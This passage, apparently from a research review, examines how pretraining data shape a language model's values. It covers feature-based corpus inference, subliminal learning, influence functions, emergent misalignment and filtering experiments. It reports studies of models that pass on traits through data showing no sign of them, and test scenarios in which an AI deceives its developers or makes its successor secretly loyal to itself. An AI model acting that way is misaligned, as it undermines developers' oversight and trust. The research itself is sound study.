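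Neither Liga and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report a test like this, though other researchers may have run one. The test requires only the passages and a model that already has a dictionary, with no new training. Without it, a developer who filters by a "contempt" feature could delete court rulings and victims' accounts of abuse but keep the neighbour's remark about "people like that".

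## What a model's features reveal about an unseen corpus

An outside auditor who has a model's weights but not its corpus must infer the corpus's contents from the model. This works only if the model's features reflect those contents in roughly the right proportions. There is good evidence that a model's internal structure reflects how often certain facts appeared in its training text, but the evidence that it does the same for values is much weaker.

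### Facts and how often the corpus repeats them

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". They counted how often each subject and object occurred together in the training text of three open models. They then measured how simple a computation each model uses to get from the subject to the object.

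When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it computes a vector s for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and a vector o at the end, from which it predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. A linear relational embedding replaces all of them with one formula for the whole relation:

o ≈ βWs + b

The researchers fit it in four steps:

1. Take eight examples of the relation, each in a prompt that also shows the model a few other examples.
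2. For each one, compute how much every entry of o changes when an entry of s changes slightly. The resulting matrix is the equivalent of the slope of a curve at one point.
3. Average the eight matrices to get W, and average what is left of o after subtracting each matrix times s to get b.
4. Multiply W by a number β, chosen for each relation, because the average slope comes out too small.

Researchers test the embedding by using it to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the formula gives "guitar", then checking whether the model now predicts that he plays the guitar. The share of such edits that succeed is the relation's causality score. This method differs from an SAE, but both are used to find the same kind of linear structure.

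Causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects occurred together. Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose count exceeded about 1,000 in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. It made no difference whether a model reached that count early or late in training.

A model can answer correctly about a relation even when its causality score is low. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars after seeing five examples, but the causality score for that relation was 44%. Each star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average in the training data.

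### Estimating counts in another model's corpus

Merullo and colleagues then reversed the inference. They fitted a regression on one model to predict how often an object, such as "The Beatles", appears in a model's training text, and tested it on another model whose corpus they could also search. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

| Basis of the prediction | Fitted on OLMo, tested on GPT-J | Fitted on GPT-J, tested on OLMo |
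|---|---|---|
| Quality of the linear embeddings | 65% | 49% |
| The model's confidence and accuracy | 42% | 41% |
| The average count every time | 31% | 41% |

The embeddings clearly helped in one direction but only slightly in the other. The criterion is also loose, since a prediction of 10,000 counts as correct if the true count is anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000. The method was barely better than always predicting the average when estimating how often a subject and object occur together.

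The regression's estimates for GPT-J's corpus varied widely in accuracy. It predicted 2,986,989 occurrences of "Australia", close to the true count of 3,582,602, but 974,550 occurrences of the constellation Boötes, which appeared 2,817 times. For Princess Diana, who appeared 27,094 times, it predicted 5,826 occurrences from a prompt about Prince William's mother and 131 from one about Prince Harry's.

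The study started from 25 factual relations and dropped one because "Antarctica" was the answer to 74% of its questions. Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations for later work, noting that models associate pilots with men, but "man" isn't a set answer to "pilot" as "Paris" is to "France". Attitudes are even harder to measure by counting words that appear together. Text that contains both "France" and "Paris" probably implies that one is the capital of the other, but "poor" and "lazy" appear together both in insults to the poor and in replies to those insults.

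### Which concepts get a feature

Templeton and colleagues found a related pattern in their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They looked for features representing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. The more common a concept was, the more likely it was to have a feature. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features in the SAE.

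Their largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so the threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a concept at that threshold would still appear about a million times. A corpus could therefore contain a great deal of text on a subject even if the dictionary has no feature for it. SAEs also recover rare features poorly in tests on artificial data, which makes a missing feature even weaker evidence that the subject is absent.

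A model can have a concept even when researchers find no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. The model may represent the others by combining more general features, such as one for London and one for suburbs.

They also could not tell whether the frequency that mattered was in the model's training text or the SAE's, because the two mixtures were very similar. An auditor who can't see the corpus has to choose the SAE's training text, so the features found may partly reflect that choice. As a check, the auditor could train SAEs for the same model on two very different collections of text. Features that appear with only one collection would be poor evidence about the model's corpus.

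### Tokenizers, where the mechanism is known

Researchers can infer what is in a model's training data very precisely when they know exactly how the data shaped it. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Developers often publish tokenizers even for closed models, so that customers can estimate their costs.

Byte-pair encoding, the usual tokenization algorithm, starts from single bytes. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. The list of merges therefore records which pair was most frequent at each step.

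Suppose the text is a mixture of English and computer code, and that α is the share of code. The pair "th" occurs 30 times per 1,000 characters of English and 5 times per 1,000 characters of code. A semicolon followed by a line break occurs 20 times per 1,000 characters of code and never in English. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, then

20α ≥ 30(1 − α) + 5α

and code must make up at least two-thirds of the text. Every merge adds more inequalities like this. Hayase and colleagues use a standard optimization method, linear programming, to find the shares that violate them least.

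When tokenizers were trained on mixtures of ten languages with known shares, estimates of those shares were typically off by less than 0.02 percentage points. The typical error was about 1.3 points for five kinds of English text, which differ less in their letter pairs. The same method can be applied to commercial tokenizers and suggests, for example, that about 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code.

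The method estimates the makeup of the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. For Meta's first Llama model, it estimated that 23% of the text was books, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model's training data. OLMo reuses a tokenizer that another group trained on the Pile, so the method would describe the Pile instead of Dolma, the corpus used to train OLMo.

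No known rule of this kind connects the amount of contempt in a corpus to a feature for contempt. The tokenizer method can't estimate that amount either, because texts that mock the poor and texts that defend them use much the same letter pairs.

### The same trait from different texts

A representation of contempt could help a language model predict the next word whether it was trained on manifestos or on editorials that quote them, so either corpus might produce the same feature.

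Different training texts can give a model similar preferences. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, fine-tuned a small model on synthetic documents containing statements that bears are the animal people love most. Moving those statements from the end of each document to the start left the model about equally fond of bears. Writing them in the first person made its preference stronger. An auditor who measured only the strength of the preference couldn't tell where the statements appeared in the documents, or whether a stronger preference came from more statements or from different wording.

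### Biases that grow or reverse

Even when a model's bias comes from its corpus, the size of that bias can be a misleading guide to the corpus. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared words for men and women in Dolma with more than three million responses from OLMo models about 220 occupations. Their score is the average distance from an equal split, so 0 means men and women appear equally often and 0.5 means only one of them appears.

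| Text | Score | Comparable split |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | 75 to 25 |
| OLMo 7B after pretraining | 0.35 | 85 to 15 |
| OLMo 7B after instruction training | 0.21 | 71 to 29 |
| OLMo 7B after preference training as well | 0.25 | 75 to 25 |

The gender imbalance was larger in the pretrained model's responses than in its training data, mostly because the responses mentioned women even less often. Some of the increase may come from the measurement, because Thaler and colleagues discarded responses that mentioned both men and women, which can make an imbalance look larger.

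The final model had the same score as the corpus, but the model mentioned women more often than men in most occupations. An auditor with only that model could correctly estimate the size of the corpus's imbalance but wrongly conclude that it favored women. Yu and colleagues found that later training can also change moral directions, so the pretrained version is the better one to examine.

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) reports a larger mismatch in a model trained on hospital notes. Of 32 significant differences between demographic groups in the model's predictions, 21 ran opposite to the word frequencies in the notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as common in notes about Black patients as in notes about white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men.

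Soetan concludes that the model generated most of the bias itself, but the evidence for this is weak. Tossing a fair coin 32 times would give a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 about one time in nine. The model started from BERT, whose earlier training text Soetan did not count. Soetan also took each patient's race from hospital records, and the notes may not mention it.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues more broadly that models typically exaggerate the biases in their data and also develop new ones. Its example of a new bias is a preference for text written by language models over text written by people, which is unlikely to come from the training data.

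### Traits from data that never mention them

Sometimes the text that gave a model a trait contains no visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in *Nature*, in 2026. The standard experiment, which Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated, goes as follows:

1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
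2. Have it continue thousands of short sequences of numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Train a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining sequences, without telling it anything about cats.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

When Feng and colleagues trained a student model on 25,800 sequences, it named the cat 87% of the time if they trained only a low-rank adapter (a very small add-on to its weights) and 3% of the time if they trained all its weights.

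The effect also depends on the prompt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training. Without those instructions, it mentioned wolves in 13%, close to the untrained model's 9%. Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all of a model's weights, and Feng and colleagues found that doing so mainly requires far more data, so Nief and colleagues go too far in concluding that the effect is a by-product of adapters.

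A toy example shows how training on numbers can pass a liking for cats from a teacher model to a student. Both models have two weights, a and b, which start at zero. A model's number output is a + b, and its liking for cats is a. Telling the teacher to love cats works like raising its a to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. Training the student to match that output raises its a and b equally, since both affect the output equally, until each is 0.5. The student now likes cats half as much as the teacher does, despite training only on numbers. If the student had started out differently, the weights that produce its numbers might not affect its liking for cats, and then matching the teacher's numbers would not make it like cats.

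Cloud and colleagues make a more general version of this argument in their theoretical analysis of a teacher and student with the same starting weights. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights. Tang and colleagues have since found some, but it is much weaker. They compared students with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. Among students in the Pythia family of small models that outscored every control, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data.

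Part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher begins its answers with each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only those frequencies. The random numbers still produced 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that other teams had destroyed the effect by shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data. The signal therefore probably takes different forms in different models.

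A teacher model can also pass a trait to a student through data the teacher didn't write. Aden-Ali and colleagues start from an existing collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They score each pair by how much an instruction such as "You love owls" would shift the teacher towards the preferred answer, then train the student on the highest-scoring pairs. Feng and colleagues confirmed that such a selection can transmit a preference. A corpus could therefore carry a trait through the selection of ordinary documents, and reading them one at a time might not reveal it.

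However, the preference is sometimes visible in the data. In a related experiment, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and a filter is meant to remove any sign of its preference. Later studies found that people and language models could often still spot traces of the preference in the filtered answers.

These experiments undermine the inference that a model which likes cats must have read text that praises them. They don't affect the weaker inference that its training text mentioned cats, because the student already knew about cats from its pretraining. It is also uncertain whether the student likes cats at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies can't distinguish a student that acquires the teacher's preference from one that acquires only the concept the teacher favours.

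According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues also caution that they chose simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees. The effect probably matters less for a corpus written by many people than for synthetic data generated with a version of the same model.

### What an outsider can claim

An auditor who has only a model can defend some claims about its corpus better than others.

| Claim | Support from the model alone |
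|---|---|
| The training text mentions the Byzantine Empire | Strong, if the model knows specific facts about it |
| "Australia" appears about three million times | Rough, and often wrong by more than a factor of ten |
| The text contains no contempt for beggars | None from a missing feature |
| Contempt for the poor appears in 2% of documents | None so far |
| Most writers who mention that contempt share it | None so far |

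To estimate how common or how widely endorsed a value is, researchers would need to calibrate their method, as Merullo and colleagues did for facts. The OLMo models that Tang and colleagues used would be a good place to start, because some of them began with identical weights and differ only in their pretraining corpus. Researchers could have people read a random sample of each corpus and record how often writers endorse contempt for the poor. They could then fit a regression that predicts those rates from the models' features, and test it on a corpus left out of the fit. Until a method passes such a test on open models, an auditor has no good reason to trust its estimates for a closed one.

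## Which documents give a model a trait

A document can activate a feature for contempt without making the model contemptuous, and an editorial that condemns contempt could even make the model kinder. A developer who wants to change the next model needs to know how the current one would differ if a given document had been missing from its training data. Training data attribution tries to estimate this difference.

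### Removing articles from a newspaper archive

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) defines a document's contribution to a bias as the bias score of an embedding trained on the whole corpus, minus the score of one trained without that document. The main bias score, the association test's effect size for linking men with science and women with the arts, was 1.14 for embeddings trained on 20 years of *New York Times* articles.

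Retraining once for every article would take too long, so they estimated each article's contribution with a formula. The effect of a single article is smaller than the variation between training runs, so they checked the estimates by removing sets of articles and retraining. Predicted and actual scores agreed closely (r² of at least 0.985), although the formula underestimated changes large enough to reverse the bias. Across two corpora and two association tests, removing sets chosen for their predicted effect changed the score significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for random sets.

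A simpler method, based on how often words occur together, did much worse. In a corpus of Simple English Wikipedia articles, removing the ten documents this method ranked highest lowered the effect size by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten that the formula ranked highest.

Most of the influential newspaper articles had the effect a reader would expect. Obituaries of male scientists strengthened the link between men and science, and an article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened it. Some influential articles contained only synonyms of the test's science or arts words, so a search for the words themselves would have missed them. An astronomer's obituary can strengthen the link without expressing contempt for women, and a filter that deleted it to improve the score would remove accurate history.

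The score also depended heavily on rare words. Many of the most influential articles dealt with astronomy or contained "hers", both among the rarest items in the test. Removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the effect. Some of the articles' influence therefore reflects a weakness of the test more than prejudice in the newspaper.

### The influence function

Statisticians call the formula behind such estimates an influence function. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive it by giving one document slightly more weight in training. Suppose training finds the weights θ with the lowest average loss over n documents. If document z then gets a small extra weight ε, the best value of θ shifts a little. The slope of the total loss must be zero at the new best value too, which implies

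dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. H, the Hessian, describes how the slope of the average loss changes as the weights move. Its inverse shrinks any change that would quickly make the model worse on the other documents. To get the effect on some behaviour φ, such as the probability of a certain answer, one multiplies by the gradient of φ:

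influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)

Removing the document corresponds to an ε of −1/n.

Suppose a model has a single weight, equal to its level of contempt, and is trained on three documents with contempt levels of 1, 2 and 6. If the loss on each document is half the squared distance between the weight and the document's level, training sets the weight to the average, 3. H is 1, and the gradient for the third document is 3 − 6 = −3, so that document's influence is 3. With an ε of −1/3, the formula predicts that removing the document will lower the model's contempt by 1, to 2. Retraining on the other two documents gives 1.5. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the change, because it is accurate only for small changes to the training data, and this one removes a third of it.

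For a language model, H has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it too large to compute exactly, so researchers have to approximate it. The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it, which is not true of neural networks. Researchers therefore need to retrain the model to test an influence score properly.

### From an influence function to a dot product

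To learn why a model recommended violent revenge, a researcher could take φ from that one answer. Kowal and colleagues tried this with an answer that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The influential training examples contained features for legal terms and tax relief, which related more to the answer's wording than to its cruelty.

An alternative, Concept Influence, measures how training data affects a concept instead of the answer. Let v be a direction that stands for the concept, and a(x) the model's activation on a test prompt x. The behaviour to explain is v · a(x), the strength of the concept in that activation. For the answer about revenge, this method found training examples with features for oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

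The direction here was a persona vector, which represents a character trait such as evil, though a direction can also come from an SAE or a probe. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers make a persona vector. They prompt a model to express the trait and then its opposite, and keep the coherent answers in which it succeeded. The vector is the average activation over the answers that express the trait minus the average over those that express its opposite.

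Concept Influence takes as long to compute as the standard method. Kowal and colleagues simplify it in four steps, each of which discards something:

1. Replace H with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This discards the resistance of the other training documents, so a change that would damage the model's performance on them counts as much as one that wouldn't.
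2. Write both gradients in terms of activations. The influence becomes −vᵀMg, where g is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activation. The matrix M describes how far a change in the weights that alters the activation on z also alters it on x. Replacing M with the identity matrix leaves −v · g. This discards the test prompt, and with it any check on whether learning from the document carries over to the situation of interest.
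3. Replace −g with the activation on the answer in the training example minus the activation on the answer the model would have given. The result is the projection difference, v · [a(training answer) − a(own answer)]. This discards the actual gradient and assumes that training moves the activation straight from one answer to the other.
4. Leave out the model's own answer, so that only v · a(training answer) remains. This discards the comparison with what the model does already.

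The final dot product is close to the score an auditor uses to rank documents by how strongly they activate a feature. This ranking can therefore roughly estimate influence, but the estimate depends on all four simplifications.

The fourth step can reverse a ranking. Let v be (1, 0). In one training example, a user asks for a villain's speech and gets one, with activation (5, 1). The model would have written a similar speech anyway, with activation (4.8, 1). In another example, a user asks about a sick neighbour and gets a callous answer, with activation (2, 3). The model's own answer would have been kind, with activation (−1, 3). The dot product ranks the speech first, by 5 to 2. The projection difference ranks the callous answer first, by 3 to 0.2, and that answer probably would change the model more. These comparisons can flag examples that ordinary content filters miss, according to *Reinforcement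 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). But pretraining documents don't come as questions and answers, so an auditor would have to let the model continue each document's opening and compare the result with the original text.

Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples.

| Method | Seconds | Speed relative to the influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | 1 |
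| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1 |
| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2 |
| Dot product | 57 | 20.4 |

The times for the two slow methods don't include computing the inverse of H. At these rates, scoring ten billion documents would take about 18 years with the dot product and 370 with the influence function. A developer with a thousand such machines could finish in a week with the dot product and in four to five months with the influence function.

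### Retraining without the highest-ranked examples

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as dangerous medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Their four training sets covered medical advice, political opinions, computer code and school maths, and each contained half good and half bad examples. For each method, they ranked the examples, removed those at the top, retrained the model, and had a language model score the retrained model's answers for evil from 0 to 100.

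Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the score substantially in every set, and Concept Influence worked best for the main model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The two faster methods beat the standard influence function when the training examples resembled the test questions, as the medical advice and opinions did. With the maths mistakes, the dot product sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so reading one presumably has little effect on the direction for evil, even if training on many of them makes the model worse.

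The dot product did best on a human-written collection of more than 10,000 branching conversations, with 2–3% toxic content. Training on all the English conversations raised another model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the dot product ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8. All these evil scores are low, so the safety gain is small in absolute terms.

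All these experiments used fine-tuning, which adjusts a model that already has a direction for evil. They don't show that the same scores would find the pretraining documents that gave the model this direction, or that removing those documents would improve the model.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) also studied fine-tuning, but with training sets that contained only harmful examples. One set had 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. The researchers removed a fifth of it, chosen in different ways, and measured how often the retrained model gave misaligned answers.

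| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

In the last case, deleting about 1,180 harmful examples made the model behave worse. Removing the one-fifth of examples that a harmfulness classifier ranked most harmful had no significant effect. When the researchers mixed good and bad advice, the classifier's task was easier, and it separated the two almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 out of 1. The influence scores reached only 0.917 on the same task, but they were at least as good for choosing what to remove. A correct label for a document's content can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of deleting it.

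Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain what made some bad advice more influential. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have more influence, but selecting examples by such qualities changed the model less than selecting them by influence. The rankings also differed between models. Correlations between different models' rankings were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and education advice. Rankings from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from another model still helped with filtering, but usually less than the model's own. This is a problem for a developer who uses the current model's scores to choose training data for the next one.

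### From misbehaviour to features to web pages

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used SAE features to look for the web text behind emergent misalignment. For each of four open chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, they trained some copies on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and others on good advice about the same subjects. They then compared the two kinds of copy to find the features whose activity had changed most, and used those features' labels to select about 30 per model, including features for manipulation, mockery and chatbots without restrictions.

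To test whether these features control behaviour, they added each feature's direction to a well-behaved model's activations while it wrote. About one feature in five produced harmful but coherent answers to open-ended questions. The strongest feature did so 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on harmful advice. Turning certain features down in the misbehaving copies brought the rate close to 1%. Features chosen at random from the same group of highly changed ones had almost no effect, so the labels helped to find features that affect behaviour. The size of a feature's change did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour.

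Vetter and colleagues then looked for text associated with 23 of the features. Because the models' pretraining corpora are secret, the researchers instead used one million web pages from an open corpus, spread evenly over 24 topics. They ranked the pages by each feature's average activation and examined the top 1,000. These included descriptions of villains on fan sites, stories about domination, and sarcastic opinion posts, but also first-person accounts of abuse.

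As a first check, the researchers took one feature at a time and trained its model on the top 1,000 pages for that feature. Of the 23 features, 21 became more active. If rises and falls were equally likely, 21 or more would rise about once in 30,000 tries. But training on almost any web text might raise some of these features, and the researchers' comparisons with random pages don't cover this check.

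To test whether the pages could produce the misbehaviour, the researchers had a language model rewrite selected top pages for three features as answers to questions, keeping the original content and tone. Training on these answers, which were based on human-written pages, did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Gemma 3 27B had the highest rate of harmful answers, at 4.58%, and 32% of its answers were incoherent.

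A language model then wrote new dialogues, using the pages only as a source of ideas. After training on these dialogues, Gemma 3 gave harmful answers 10.42% of the time, and fewer than 10% of its answers were incoherent. Training on dialogues based on random pages led to harmful answers 3.96% of the time. Gemma 2 9B reached 10.83% after training on dialogues based on the pages for Gemma 3's feature, so the effect wasn't limited to the model used to rank the pages.

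These percentages come from small samples. Each model gave 30 answers to each of eight questions, so 10.42% is 25 harmful answers and 4.58% is 11. But across models and training settings, the odds of a harmful answer were about 2.3 times as high with dialogues based on top pages as with those based on random ones (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The pages' content made a difference, but mainly after a language model rewrote it as dialogue. The experiment can't separate the effect of the dialogue form from that of the model's phrasing. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, because it works mainly between copies of the same model, and the dialogues came from a different model, GPT-4o-mini.

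Human-written pages may still be harmful in pretraining, even though they failed here. The models had probably trained on many similar pages already, so another thousand may have had little effect. Edited web pages are also odd answers for a chat model to imitate, and random human-written pages caused much the same incoherence.

Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the models were trained on any of these pages, and that a page can activate a feature without having helped create it. Testing whether it did would require adding or removing such pages during pretraining, which was beyond their budget. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did alter pretraining data in a related way.

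### Tracing a mechanism during pretraining

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did change the data during pretraining, but their models were small (14 to 160 million parameters) and they mainly studied induction heads, which have nothing to do with values. An induction head is a component that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. If "Mr Darcy" appeared earlier in a text and "Mr" appears again, an induction head makes "Darcy" more likely to follow. They used an influence function in which φ measures how well one head does this, and considered only that head's weights.

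Leaving out the most influential samples, up to a tenth of the total, made the attention heads form later, and repeating those samples made them form sooner. The same changes to random samples had almost no effect. Many of the influential samples were repetitive LaTeX or XML code, and some were strings of meaningless characters, which selecting documents by subject would have missed.

However, the heads eventually became about as strong whether the researchers had removed or repeated the influential samples. They continued to develop even when the model trained on only 5% of the samples from the period studied. If a trait forms the same way, removing the most influential documents might only delay it. But this may not hold for an attitude like contempt for the poor, because almost any text contains repeated patterns, while few documents express that attitude. Chen and colleagues have only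 preliminary results for SAE features.

Persona vectors also form early. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and found usable vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors could also steer the finished chat model. Later text refined them, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones. But if so little text is enough to form a usable direction for evil, there may be no small set of documents whose removal would prevent it.

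### What text matching can't show

A developer with the corpus can also search it for passages from the model's answers. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. The tool uses a sorted index of 4.6 trillion tokens to find long, unusual stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, and shows the matching documents within seconds.

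In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the tool on 26,382 English answers that OLMo 2 32B gave to moral questions. Only about 3.1% of the tokens were part of a match. Most matches were in the reasoning and few were in the final verdicts. Right and wrong answers had nearly the same overlap. The researchers conclude that the model generalises from varied text more than it repeats moral judgements from its training data.

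That is reasonable evidence against copying, but it doesn't identify the documents that shaped the verdicts. A model could learn to condemn theft from ten thousand sermons without repeating a sentence from any of them. It could also repeat a phrase that appears on hundreds of pages, so that removing any one page would change nothing. Liu et al. and Farid et al. both warn that a match between an answer and a document does not show that the document caused the answer.

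Exact matching can also fail when someone changes a few words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to find the source of longer pieces of code after the researchers renamed variables and other identifiers, because each new name interrupted the match. OLMoTrace would have the same difficulty with a paraphrased insult.

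A looser search for shared words works well for facts but poorly for style. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, one on Wikipedia summaries and one on literary texts. They had the models write sentences, then looked for the training passages behind each one. To compare search methods, they trained the model for one more step on the passages each method found and measured how much this changed the probability of the sentence.

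For Wikipedia, the top passage by word matching changed the probability by 159%, compared with 134% for the gradient-based method. For literary sentences, the top 20 passages by word matching changed it by 104%, compared with 471% for the gradient-based method and 43% for random passages. Retraining the model without the literary passages supported this result, although this test covered only four sentences. Contempt is probably more like style than like a fact, because people can express it about almost any subject and in almost any words. Word matching would therefore probably miss much of the text that taught a model to be contemptuous.

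## What happened when pretraining data were filtered for values

The last premise of the argument for filtering is that removing flagged documents changes the next model's values as intended. The direct test is to train one model from scratch on a filtered corpus and another on the whole corpus, then compare them. Few researchers can afford this, but Cameron Tice and colleagues did it for *Alignment Pretraining*. They estimate that each model took about 20,000 GPU hours, or roughly $35,000. Their filter matched words instead of features, so the experiment tests this premise without depending on whether features are stable or well labelled.

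### Removing discussion of AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether models behave worse because their training text often describes AI systems behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included higher-quality text. For one model, they first used a blocklist to remove any document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a negative word, such as "robot" with "kills". The list flagged 9.3% of the web text, which they replaced by repeating documents they had kept.

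Two other models were trained on the whole corpus plus documents that language models had written for this training, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In one set of documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations choose to do something harmful, such as deceiving their developers, while in the other set they make good choices.

To compare the models, the researchers told each one that it was an AI and asked it 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two options. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 were held out, meaning that no documents were written to match them. The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training, on example conversations and pairs of better and worse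 answers, and tested them again.

| Training data | Misaligned choices before post-training (held-out questions) | Misaligned choices after post-training (held-out questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 44.7% (39.6%) | 33.5% (31.3%) |
| Filtered corpus | 30.9% (21.7%) | 27.7% (23.1%) |
| Whole corpus, negative documents added throughout | 50.8% (40.1%) | 20.9% (14.5%) |
| Whole corpus, negative documents added only at the end | 73.5% (67.9%) | 42.6% (38.1%) |
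| Whole corpus, positive documents added throughout | 9.2% (5.9%) | 9.3% (7.1%) |

Before post-training, filtering cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Adding negative documents throughout raised the rate to 51%, but made no real difference on the held-out questions. Adding positive documents cut it to 9%, even though all the original stories about murderous robots were still in the corpus. A model with both the filter and the positive documents did only slightly better, at 4%.

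The effect of the filter is less certain than the effect of the positive documents. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50%. The model trained on the whole corpus was the most prone to choosing by position, so part of its 45% may come from trouble with the format. The researchers also trained each model only once, and the variation between runs is unknown. Neither problem is likely to explain the drop to 9% with the positive documents.

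The blocklist was designed to catch every hostile portrayal of AI, even if that meant deleting many harmless documents, so it removed much of the discussion of AI in general. "Machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the terms that triggered it most often. Before post-training, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy on a personality questionnaire. Tice and colleagues think this happened because the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should behave, which pushed its answers towards chance.

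### When bad text led to a better model

Before post-training, the filtered model did best of the first three in the table and the one with added negative documents did worst, as expected if removing bad content improves a model's values and adding it makes them worse. After post-training, the model trained on negative documents throughout did best. It chose the misaligned option 21% of the time, compared with 28% for the filtered model and 34% for the unfiltered one. In these tests the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but the order was the same without that instruction.

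When the researchers added negative documents only in a final billion tokens of training, they used about a tenth as many, and the finished model did worse than the unfiltered one. The same kind of document therefore improved or harmed the finished model depending on when it appeared in training, but a score based only on the document's content would be the same in both cases.

Tice and colleagues suggest that undesirable behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was exposed to it early. They also note that in many of the positive documents, the AI considers the harmful option and rejects it. The filtered model was trained on almost no documents about an AI facing such a choice, so it may not have learned the reasons against the harmful option. Both explanations are tentative, and the first fits one result poorly. The misalignment rate of the model trained on negative documents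 throughout fell sharply near the start of the 50-billion-token stage, before any post-training and while its training data still included such documents. The researchers have no clear explanation for this drop.

The effect of adding good examples also depended on the kind of document. The researchers rewrote public-domain fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, to include a loyal AI companion, but these stories worked much less well than short documents about situations close to the test questions. The positive documents also did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

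### Toxic text and later correction

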